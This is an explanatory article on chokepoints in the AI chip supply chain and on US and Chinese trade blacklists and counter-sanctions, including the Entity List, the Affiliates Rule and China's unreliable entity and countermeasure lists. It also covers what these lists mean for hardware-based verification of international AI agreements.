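# Retaliatory blacklists and counter-sanctions in the AI hardware supply chain

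## How AI chips are made and how governments restrict trade in them

The United States and China each keep official lists of foreign companies with which they bar or restrict trade. The US Commerce Department runs the best known, the Entity List, and China's Ministry of Commerce runs several others. Each government has at times answered the other's listings with new ones. Many of the listed companies make or buy AI hardware. At several steps in making that hardware, a single firm or country does nearly all the work.

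The central product is the AI accelerator, a processor that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. No country makes one alone. Usually an American company designs it, a Taiwanese company manufactures it on Dutch machines and joins it to Korean memory, and Chinese refineries supply some of the metals. Five economies account for about three-quarters of the value added in semiconductors, according to an OECD estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Accelerators depend on several products that have no substitute and whose production is even more concentrated, which the OECD says such totals can hide.

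### From the refinery to the data centre

The supply chain starts with refined materials. Gallium, a metal used in power-handling and optical components, has no ore of its own, so refiners recover it as a by-product of aluminium production. Almost all of the world's supply comes from China. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared several minerals and found that refining was more concentrated than mining for each one. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths, metals best known for their use in strong magnets, but processes 90% of them. Its dominance therefore depends more on its refineries than on its mineral deposits, and other countries could in principle build refineries too. China also produces 87% of silicon metal, the raw material for wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips.

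The next stage is design, where Nvidia leads, followed by AMD and Broadcom. All three are American. A flagship chip has 50 to 200 billion transistors, too many to lay out by hand, so engineers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three vendors dominate: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and a division of the German company Siemens. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put their joint share above 85%, while Akimitsu puts it at 74%. The gap may come partly from different definitions of the market, since the higher figure includes simulation software and the hardware on which designers test chips before manufacture. Switching is slow because a designer who changes one tool must run all the later stages again, and manufacturers require particular programs for the final checks.

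The manufacturer then uses light to print the design onto a wafer, layer by layer, in a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Chipmakers also need tools to deposit, etch and inspect the layers. The market for these tools is a little wider. Five firms sell about 70% of all wafer-fabrication equipment, according to Akimitsu.

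Most accelerator designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For advanced accelerators, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 71% in the second quarter of 2025 and 75% in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung had 6% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5%. These figures cover old and new kinds of chip together, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips. The figure usually quoted for the most advanced chips, 92% in Taiwan, comes from 2021 research and is better read as "nearly all" than as a current measurement.

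High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM grew from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron supply essentially the whole market. China's CXMT makes 10% of the world's ordinary working memory, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), but it has no measurable share of HBM.

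Packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In TSMC's method, called CoWoS, the two sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon whose wiring allows far denser connections than a conventional package. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Phones and personal computers use much of the rest. Restrictions on HBM therefore affect little besides AI, whereas restrictions on advanced processors in general would affect much of the electronics industry.

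Finally, assemblers mount the packaged chips on boards and put the boards into servers. Much of this work happens in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia, and some happens closer to customers, in places such as Mexico. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this segment as much harder to trace than the earlier ones because it involves so many parts and firms. The servers go to data centres, mostly American ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself.

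### Who can cut off whom

A chokepoint is a step held by so few suppliers that a state controlling them can cut others off. The main ones are these.

| Step | Leading suppliers and share | Country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | 99% | China | Akimitsu |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% | China | Akimitsu |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, 74% to over 85% | United States, Germany | Akimitsu; Kundojjala and colleagues |
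| AI accelerators | Nvidia, about 86% | United States | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | Akimitsu |
| Foundry, all chips | TSMC, 75% (third quarter of 2026) | Taiwan | Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026, rounded) | South Korea, United States | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan | Akimitsu |

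China's chokepoints are in raw materials, while the United States and its allies and partners hold chokepoints at nearly every later stage of the supply chain. Beijing can restrict exports from Chinese refineries on its own because they are in China. Washington can regulate Nvidia, Synopsys, Cadence and Micron directly, but ASML is under Dutch jurisdiction, TSMC under Taiwan's and SK Hynix under South Korea's. To restrict exports by those three companies, American officials have to persuade another government or claim authority over goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

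Akimitsu also explains why gallium matters despite its low cost. When the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the finished product rises by roughly 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost, or ∂ln C/∂ln p = θ, where C is the product's unit cost, p the input's price and θ the input's share of cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a component's cost, doubling its price would add about 0.1% to that cost. But if the gallium does not arrive at all, nobody can make the component at any price. Because the threat comes from withholding supply, governments use permits here rather than taxes.

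Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. Epoch AI names high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the key bottleneck. US restrictions have held down Huawei's output, but they have also reduced the competition it faces from Nvidia in China. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, at least by rated performance, because official Nvidia exports paused after Washington tightened its rules.

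### The vocabulary of trade restrictions

Most of the goods in this chain are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same accelerator can train a model that analyzes medical scans or one that identifies targets for a drone.

An export control is a government rule on what may leave the country or where it may go. In 2023, for example, China began to require government permission, called a licence, for exports of gallium and germanium. A licence normally covers a particular seller, item and buyer, and the buyer's government can still block a licensed sale. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China. McGuire argued against this loosening of controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The trade outlet Forkast reported that Washington cleared sales to ten Chinese companies in May 2026, including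 Alibaba and ByteDance, and that the deals then stalled because Chinese regulators had not approved them.

A re-export is a shipment of imported goods to another country, e.g. when a server sent from the United States to Malaysia is then sent on to China. Exporting governments worry about re-exports because they can deliver goods to countries that export controls are meant to keep them from. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, so the gap is only suggestive.

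When the United States claims authority over that second leg, it is applying an extraterritorial rule, which regulates dealings between parties outside a state's own territory. HBM is a clearer example. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, worth about $1.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. New American controls then almost entirely closed the Chinese market, although the seller was Korean and the buyers were Chinese.

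A sanction is a penalty that a government places on a foreign state, company or person to punish conduct or change it. For example, a government imposes a sanction when it freezes an arms maker's bank accounts and forbids its own citizens to deal with the firm, whatever the firm sells. Export controls have the narrower stated aim of keeping an item from certain recipients. In practice, officials often use one tool for the other's purpose, and much of the dispute between Washington and Beijing is over whether a given measure is a sanction or an export control.

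Each of these measures targets either a good or a company. A control on a good applies to every buyer in the restricted country, while a listing applies to a particular company and may cover goods that others in the same country can buy freely. Companies therefore work around them differently. Nvidia responded to American limits on chip performance with the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, but the United States later tightened the rules on that chip too. A weaker chip does not help a listed company if the listing also covers it, but the company can try to buy through a subsidiary. The United States moved to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule on companies owned by listed parties, but the rule has since been suspended. Listings are also easier to reciprocate, because a government that has no equivalent of EUV machines to withhold can still list a foreign company.

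### Why the same hardware matters for verification

AI safety verification means ways for one state to check that another keeps its commitments on how it develops or uses AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers may release powerful models widely only after testing them for risks to international security and finding those risks manageable. A state that accepts such a rule will want to know that its rival is not skipping the tests. Most proposals focus on computing hardware, because frontier AI work takes thousands of high-end chips running for months, and chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has countless other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up almost no space. If inspectors know where the large stocks of accelerators are and can account for what they have been doing, a state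 has few ways to hide a secret training run. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology for this remains unbuilt or untested.

Counting AI chips looks possible because the supply chain is narrow. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that monitoring start with HBM production, processor fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, and also cover EUV machines. Governments now cut each other off at several of these steps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also conclude that having so few suppliers makes it feasible to monitor production, but they assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Blacklists are one such friction, though they need not all hinder verification. Baker and colleagues count export controls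 among the ways to keep AI hardware in states that cooperate. Evidence is therefore needed to settle whether the United States and China, by answering each other's listings with more listings, make it less feasible to check later whether either is keeping its promises about AI.

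## The US Entity List and what it does to a listed company

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, created the Entity List in February 1997. It was meant to warn exporters about foreign buyers who might divert American goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction (BIS, *Entity List*). The first edition had four firms on it. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counted 3,313 firms from 88 countries, 1,097 of them Chinese. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added an average of about 140 a year, including 308 in 2024.

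A listing restricts what a company can buy. It does not freeze the company's money or stop Americans from buying its products. The Treasury Department can do both through a separate list.

### Getting on the list and getting off it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may list a foreign party if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS sets out this test in *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, a section of the US export rules. The bar is much lower than for a criminal conviction, because the company need not have broken any law and a risk of future conduct is enough.

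The grounds for listing are also broad. The section's examples include supporting terrorists, supplying weapons in ways that harm US interests, and obstructing US checks on where exported goods end up. BIS can even list a company because its host government persistently fails to arrange such a check. Human rights count as a foreign policy interest, and in October 2019 BIS listed the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii over surveillance in Xinjiang. In 2020 it listed firms that had helped China build on disputed reefs in the South China Sea.

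The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are added to the list and which are removed. Its members are the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member agency can propose a company, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. Adding a name takes a majority, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal in the committee. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to two higher interagency boards and finally to the President.

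Once BIS publishes the entry, anyone who wants to send the company goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules needs a licence first. This includes foreign resellers because, as Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* points out, a good covered by the US rules usually stays covered through every later sale, in any country. BIS can limit the requirement to certain items, but according to Albertson and colleagues it applies in practice to everything the export rules cover, including ordinary products. An American firm that wanted to supply monitoring equipment to a listed Chinese data-centre operator would therefore probably need a licence, even if both governments wanted the monitoring.

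Each entry also states how officials will judge licence applications. The usual policy is a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless given a good reason not to, although exporters can always apply (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Some entries are milder, so two listed companies can face quite different restrictions. For the foundry SMIC, listed in December 2020, the presumption of denial applied to items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, the more advanced generations, according to *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024).

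A listed company can ask BIS in writing to remove or change its entry. The member agencies vote on the request under the same rules, and the company has no further administrative appeal. The committee also reviews the whole list regularly. Removals are nonetheless rare, and Albertson and colleagues found that many only correct clerical errors.

### Goods made abroad: the Huawei case

BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, four months after US prosecutors unsealed an indictment that accused the company of evading sanctions on Iran and stealing trade secrets. American suppliers now needed licences to sell to it. But TSMC made Huawei's most important chips in Taiwan, using designs from Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon. Chips shipped from Taiwan to China generally fell outside the US rules unless American parts made up enough of their value.

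BIS closed this route with a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Such rules already existed for other purposes, and in May 2020 BIS wrote one aimed at Huawei. Foreign plants that used certain American tools or software now needed a licence to supply chips made to Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August 2020 BIS removed the design condition. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei the following month.

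The Huawei rule requires a US licence for the sale of a foreign-made item that meets two conditions. First, the item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Second, Huawei must be a buyer, recipient or user of the item, or the seller must know that the item will go into something Huawei makes or orders. The seller needs the licence even if no American company takes part in the sale and the goods never enter the United States. The first condition excludes very little in practice, because advanced chip plants nearly everywhere use American equipment.

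BIS marks companies subject to this rule with a footnote in the Entity List, and Huawei has footnote 1. For companies with footnote 1, officials consider licence applications case by case if the foreign-made item can support only 4G or older telecoms equipment. Companies that BIS connects with supercomputing and advanced chips have footnote 4 and face a separate product rule. The rule for footnote 5 companies restricts foreign-made chipmaking equipment but mostly exempts exporters from a group of partner countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands. A listed company without a footnote faces the ordinary licence requirement but none of these special rules.

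Several other leading Chinese AI and chip companies are on the list. BIS added the memory maker YMTC and the AI chip designer Cambricon in 2022. It added the server maker Inspur and two more chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, in 2023, and Zhipu, which develops large language models, in January 2025.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and any branch that was not legally distinct from it. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying American goods unless BIS listed it too. A listing under China also did not normally cover the company's sales office in Malaysia. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary, and BIS would have to find it and publish another entry.

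The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced the older test with one based on ownership. It extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed parties together hold 50% or more, directly or through other companies. The Treasury has long used the same threshold for its sanctions. The Bureau has suspended the rule, most recently until January 2027 under its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), so the older test applies for now.

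The test can be written as a procedure. Let R be the set of restricted companies, which at first contains only the listed ones. Add any foreign company i for which

Σ s(j, i) ≥ 50%, summing over every owner j in R,

where s(j, i) is the share of company i that owner j holds. Then repeat with the larger set until no more companies qualify.

Suppose that listed company A holds 40% of company C, and listed company B holds 15%. Neither holds half, but together they hold 55%, so the rule restricts C, even if A and B don't cooperate and neither has any say in how C is run. C is also subject to the stricter owner's terms. If A's entry allows case-by-case review and B's carries a presumption of denial, the presumption applies to C, although B holds only 15%. If B is Huawei, the foreign direct product rule for Huawei also applies to C, so a foreign plant that uses American tools would need a licence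 to sell chips to C.

The rule also applies further down a chain of ownership. Suppose C holds 50% of D, and D holds 60% of E. The rule restricts D because C is restricted and holds half of it, and then restricts E because D holds more than half of it. Yet A and B's combined economic stake in E is only 55% × 50% × 60%, or 16.5%. Suppose instead that A holds 45% of F, no other listed company has a stake in F, and F holds all of G. A's economic stake in G is 45%, nearly three times as large, but the rule restricts neither F nor G because A holds less than half of F. BIS still calls a large minority stake like this a red flag, and the exporter has to investigate before shipping.

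Exporters are responsible for finding out who owns their customers. Liability is strict, so an exporter can be penalised for supplying a restricted subsidiary even if it didn't know who owned it, although what it knew affects the size of the penalty. If an exporter knows that a listed company holds a stake in a customer but not how large the stake is, it must find out, identify an exception that applies or apply for a licence. BIS acknowledged that checking ownership would be harder where companies are private and ownership records are poor. The government's search tool would no longer list every restricted company.

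Estimates of how many companies the rule covers come mainly from firms that sell ownership data. WireScreen (2025) started from about 1,300 China-related parties on the list and found more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule would restrict. That total includes companies that had already closed or lost their registration, and only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. Sayari (2025) estimated tens of thousands of unlisted entities worldwide. Kharon (2025), which made its estimate before BIS published the rule, expected thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. All three sell tools for the checks the rule requires, so they had a commercial reason to stress its reach. A large multiple is still plausible, because a conglomerate can own hundreds of companies and the rule would restrict every qualifying one at once.

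BIS expected only 245 additional licence applications a year. Most of the subsidiaries may buy few American goods. Sellers may also give up on a customer when they expect a refusal, and the number of applications would then be a poor measure of how much trade the rule stops.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Entity List and the Pentagon's list have different legal effects, though news reports often call both "blacklists". Under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, the Defense Department names companies it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The grounds include links to the Chinese armed forces and contributions to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military industry. The list had roughly one hundred companies when Albertson and colleagues described it.

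The Pentagon's list affects a company's sales to the US military. From June 2026 the Defense Department may not sign contracts directly with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy their goods and services through others either. The list imposes no export licence requirement. The Pentagon added Tencent, which runs China's largest messaging service and develops AI models, in January 2025, but Tencent was not put on the Entity List. American exporters could therefore keep supplying it under the same rules as any other Chinese buyer. Tencent objected to the designation, and its share price fell.

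The January 2025 edition of the Pentagon's list also named Huawei, SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT, and the Pentagon added more companies in June 2026. Huawei, SMIC and YMTC were also on the Entity List at that point, so they faced both sets of restrictions. CXMT, like Tencent, was only on the Pentagon's list.

### What happens to suppliers and to listed companies

Economists have studied the effects of listing by comparing firms before and after it. In a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues looked first at American suppliers. They identified Chinese parties added to the Entity List and two smaller BIS lists, then used a commercial database to find which American firms had been selling to them. They compared these suppliers with similarly sized American firms in the same industry that also exported to China but whose customers BIS had not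 listed.

Suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as Washington intended. They also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75% more often and formed 60 to 68% fewer new Chinese relationships. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings, or feared that an unlisted buyer would pass goods on to a listed one. The researchers found no sign that suppliers made up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries over the next three years.

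In the 20 days after a listing, the average affected supplier's shares fell 2.5%, after adjusting for wider market movements. That equals $857 million in market value per supplier, or about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers in the study. The suppliers' revenue later fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to similar firms, while their investment did not fall significantly.

The $130 billion is an estimate of lost stock-market value, not lost sales, and is scaled up from an average across very different firms. For the results on revenue and jobs, the researchers kept only cases in which a customer's first listing was also the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. This excluded 17 of 156 cases and could make the effect look larger, though they report that the full sample gave similar but noisier results. The study does not measure any security benefit, so it cannot show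 whether the listings were worth their cost.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that the listed Chinese companies lost American suppliers but gained new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers stayed about the same. Revenue rose at the non-American firms that already supplied them. For several years, Chinese chipmakers could still buy lithography machines with no American equivalent from ASML, until the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

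The number of suppliers did not change, but the replacements may not have been as good. Listing seems to have made companies smaller without driving them out of business. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones. They found that average revenue over the five years after listing was 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. They found no significant change in profit or in solvency, the ability to cover long-term debts.

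These are very large effects for a measure that restricts only what a company can buy. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the companies made worse products without American components, that they could not fill orders, or that customers saw the listing as a warning. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

The study also covers only the 149 of 1,227 Chinese entries that had enough financial data, including at least three years of accounts after listing. It therefore misses companies that closed quickly and nearly all of those that BIS listed in 2023 and 2024. Leaving out failures would make listing look less harmful than it is. Two other problems could exaggerate the harm. A listed company might move business to a new affiliate, which the researchers could not systematically observe. And if customers switched from listed companies to their unlisted Chinese rivals, the comparison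 group would have grown because of the listings, which would overstate the loss to Chinese industry as a whole.

### Does listing speed up Chinese substitutes?

Washington argues that Chinese companies can turn American technology to military use, and that restricting individual companies can stop this without an embargo on China. BIS cited SMIC's ties to China's military-industrial complex when it listed the company. Under this argument, the list can succeed without destroying a company if it delays the company's access to the most advanced tools while American companies and their allies move ahead.

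Critics reply that listing gives Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers permanently. The Center for European Policy Analysis argues that the pressure is accelerating Chinese innovation while depriving American firms of the revenue they need to keep their lead. China's government accuses Washington of stretching the definition of national security to hold back commercial rivals. That complaint has some force, because the legal test allows a listing to rest on foreign policy interests that have little to do with weapons.

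Studies disagree on how the Entity List affects research and development (R&D) and innovation at listed companies. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* compared manufacturers traded on Chinese stock exchanges that were on the Entity List with those that were not, and found that listing raised R&D intensity by 16.58% in the following year, partly because of government subsidies. In *Export controls and innovation performance*, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones and also found a positive effect on innovation. But in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) applied a matching method to company data from 2015 to 2022 and found that listing raised neither R&D spending nor R&D intensity.

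Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. R&D intensity usually means R&D spending divided by sales. If a company's sales fall by 58%, as in the MITRE study, and its R&D budget stays the same, its R&D intensity more than doubles although it does no more research. A rise in intensity is weak evidence of faster innovation unless spending rises too. If spending does rise, the extra money might go towards copying parts the company could once have bought, which would help China become self-sufficient without putting it ahead.

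The evidence that listed companies find new suppliers is stronger, but the two sides draw different lessons from it. A contributor to *Back & Forth 5*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), accepted that controls reduce American firms' sales but argued that the greater danger was foreign competitors filling the gap and helping China catch up. Effective controls therefore had to block non-American sources as well. On this view, the ASML sales are a reason to extend controls to allied suppliers. Critics can answer that this leaves Chinese companies with only domestic suppliers, whose growth Washington most wants to prevent.

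It is hard to say how much of that growth the listings caused. Beijing was already subsidising a domestic chip industry before BIS listed Huawei, and some of the substitution would have happened anyway. Huawei is a leading supplier within China, but its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, which suggests that domestic substitutes are far from replacing what the restrictions took away. For someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive, the resulting delay to China could justify large losses for American suppliers. The case is weaker if the competition lasts for decades, because Chinese suppliers would have time to improve and American firms would have lost customers who helped pay for their research.

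## China's unreliable entity list and its other blacklists

For years China's foreign ministry answered American sanctions on Chinese companies only with protests. Geopolitechs' *The Operating Mechanism of China's Anti-Foreign Sanction Law* gives examples from 2000 to 2012 and dates the first countermeasures to 2020. In May 2019, the month BIS listed Huawei, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced it would draw up a list of "unreliable" foreign companies. WilmerHale's *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List* (2020) describes the plan as a countermeasure to US export enforcement, particularly against Huawei. China now has three main blacklists and rules that forbid people to obey certain foreign laws.

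### The unreliable entity list

MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) set out two grounds for listing a foreign company or person. The first is endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The second is cutting off or discriminating against a Chinese company in a way that violates "normal market transaction principles" and does serious damage. An American supplier that stops selling to Huawei because BIS requires it to could meet the second. The provisions contain no exception for companies obeying their own government, although officials must consider whether the company followed internationally accepted trade rules.

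A group of central government departments, with its office in MOFCOM, decides which companies to list. If it investigates first, the company may defend itself, but the group can skip the investigation when it considers the facts clear. The penalties can include a ban on trade with China in either direction, a ban on investing there, fines, and the loss of visas and work permits for staff. A Chinese company that needs to deal with a listed one can apply for permission.

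Officials may also set a deadline for the company to change its conduct. The penalties don't begin until after the deadline, and officials must remove a company from the list if it complies and repairs the damage. Other listed companies can apply for removal, but officials can refuse.

The main rounds of relief for listed companies have come with trade talks. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that China ended its measures against six American firms in August 2025 and suspended those against another 11 for a year from November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that MOFCOM then extended that suspension for two months from 10 November 2026 to carry out an agreement with Washington. A listed company's chances of relief may therefore depend more on its government's negotiators than on its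 own conduct.

MOFCOM first used the list in February 2023, against Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary, over arms sales to Taiwan. The list has since grown to several dozen entities, according to *Dueling lists*, an analysis of the June 2026 measures by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Most are defence companies, but in February 2025 MOFCOM added the clothing group PVH and the gene-sequencing company Illumina. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) links PVH's listing to its reported refusal to use materials from Xinjiang and suggests that Illumina may have been listed for lobbying for measures against China.

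### The control list

The control list bars exports of Chinese dual-use items to the foreign parties it names. Its detailed rules took effect in December 2024, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated them into English as *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). MOFCOM can list importers or end users that have broken the rules on how they may use Chinese goods. As with the Entity List, it can also list them for a risk of future harm, if they may endanger China's national security and interests or would use the goods for terrorism.

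MOFCOM can then prohibit or restrict dual-use exports to that party, though an exporter may apply for an exception in special circumstances. To get off the list, a company must cooperate with MOFCOM's investigation, stop the conduct, repair the harm and make any promises the ministry requires, and MOFCOM can still refuse to remove it.

The rules also let MOFCOM regulate transfers between two parties outside China if the goods are specific Chinese dual-use items, foreign products that contain them, or foreign products made with specific Chinese technology. When MOFCOM listed ten American firms in June 2026, it forbade anyone in any country to supply them with dual-use items from China, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

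MOFCOM first used the control list in January 2025, when it added 28 American entities, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China Adds 28 U.S. Entities to New Export Control List*. A separate watchlist covers foreign buyers that fail to cooperate when MOFCOM checks where exported goods have gone. These buyers can still receive dual-use items, but only under single-use licences with extra paperwork and no time limit on the ministry's decision. Sinolytics, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, counted 39 active entries on the two lists in January 2026 and 136 in June. Japanese entities, none of which were listed before 2026, made up 80 of the 136, so most of the growth was not a direct response to the United States.

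Under the same regulation, a Chinese company that receives a foreign government's request for an on-site export control check in China must report it to MOFCOM and may not agree without the ministry's consent. The fine for agreeing without consent can reach 3 million yuan, about $440,000. Since BIS treats a government's persistent failure to arrange such checks as grounds for listing, a Chinese firm willing to let American officials in could end up on the Entity List because of a decision by the Chinese government.

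### The countermeasure list

China passed its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in June 2021, after two readings in the legislature instead of the usual three. Government departments may list anyone who takes part, directly or indirectly, in drafting, deciding on or carrying out discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. The government can extend the penalties to a listed person's spouse and close family, to a listed company's senior executives, and to organisations that a listed party controls or helps to run (Huang and Tang, 2021, *China Enacts the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*). Unlike the US Affiliates Rule, the law sets no numerical threshold for ownership.

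The penalties are visa bans, freezes on property in China, a ban on anyone in China doing business with the listed party, and "other necessary measures". Any department under the State Council, China's cabinet, can impose them within its own field, but the foreign ministry has usually taken the lead. Decisions are final and courts cannot review them, but the government may lift a measure if circumstances change.

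The State Council issued implementing rules in March 2025. In *From Legislation to Action*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that the original law mainly addressed interference in China's internal affairs, such as over Taiwan or Xinjiang. The new rules give equal weight to harm to China's "sovereignty, security, or development interests", and such harm could include export controls on Chinese technology companies. They also let officials freeze intellectual property and forbid people to give data to listed parties. Listed parties can now formally apply for relief by showing that they have corrected their behaviour. According to Squire Patton Boggs, well over 150 parties have been added since 2021.

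### Rules against obeying foreign laws

A fourth instrument lists foreign laws, not companies. MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) apply when a foreign law unjustifiably stops Chinese citizens or companies from doing normal business with someone in a third country. For example, an American rule might keep a Chinese refinery from buying Iranian oil.

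A Chinese company in that position must report it to MOFCOM within 30 days. A group of departments led by MOFCOM then decides whether the foreign law is unjustified. If it is, the group can have MOFCOM issue an order forbidding compliance. Chinese companies may apply for an exemption, and MOFCOM must answer within 30 days of accepting the application. Companies that ignore the order risk a fine. A Chinese company that loses money because someone else complied with the foreign law can sue that person for compensation. The government can withdraw an order, but the rules include no appeal procedure.

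MOFCOM issued its first such order on 2 May 2026, more than five years after it published the rules. The order barred Chinese citizens and organisations from complying with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of dealing in Iranian oil (Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*).

In April 2026 the State Council issued two further decrees that carry more legal authority than MOFCOM's rules. The first created another blacklist, the Malicious Entity List, for foreigners who carry out or promote what China considers unlawful extraterritorial measures. The second lets officials investigate and punish foreign companies that interrupt normal dealings with Chinese suppliers or customers. Debevoise warns that this could cover a company that refuses a Chinese buyer because of foreign export controls. On 15 May the Ministry of Justice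 applied the first decree against the EU, ruling against its subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, according to Conventus Law.

### Did China copy the American system?

Commentators often treat China's lists as copies of US ones. Morrison Foerster's *China's New Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*, for example, describes the unreliable entity list as one that "mirrors" the US Entity List. The table compares the main instruments.

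| Instrument | Purpose | Reach | Process | Appeal or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Keep goods from foreign parties that threaten US security or foreign policy | Goods under US export rules anywhere, including some made abroad | Majority vote of a committee of departments | Written request; removal needs a unanimous vote |
| Unreliable entity list | Punish harm to China's interests or the cutting off of Chinese companies | Trade with China in both directions, investment, staff visas | Group of departments based in MOFCOM; investigation optional | Removal required if the company meets a set deadline, otherwise discretionary |
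| Control list | Keep dual-use items from risky foreign users | Chinese dual-use items, including some transfers abroad | MOFCOM | Application after correcting the conduct; discretionary |
| Countermeasure list | Answer foreign sanctions and other harm to China's interests | Property in China, entry, dealings with anyone in China | Foreign ministry or another department | Application for relief; no court review |
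| Rules of 2021 | Stop people complying with unjustified foreign laws | Chinese parties' business with third countries | Group of departments led by MOFCOM | Exemptions for Chinese parties; no appeal procedure |

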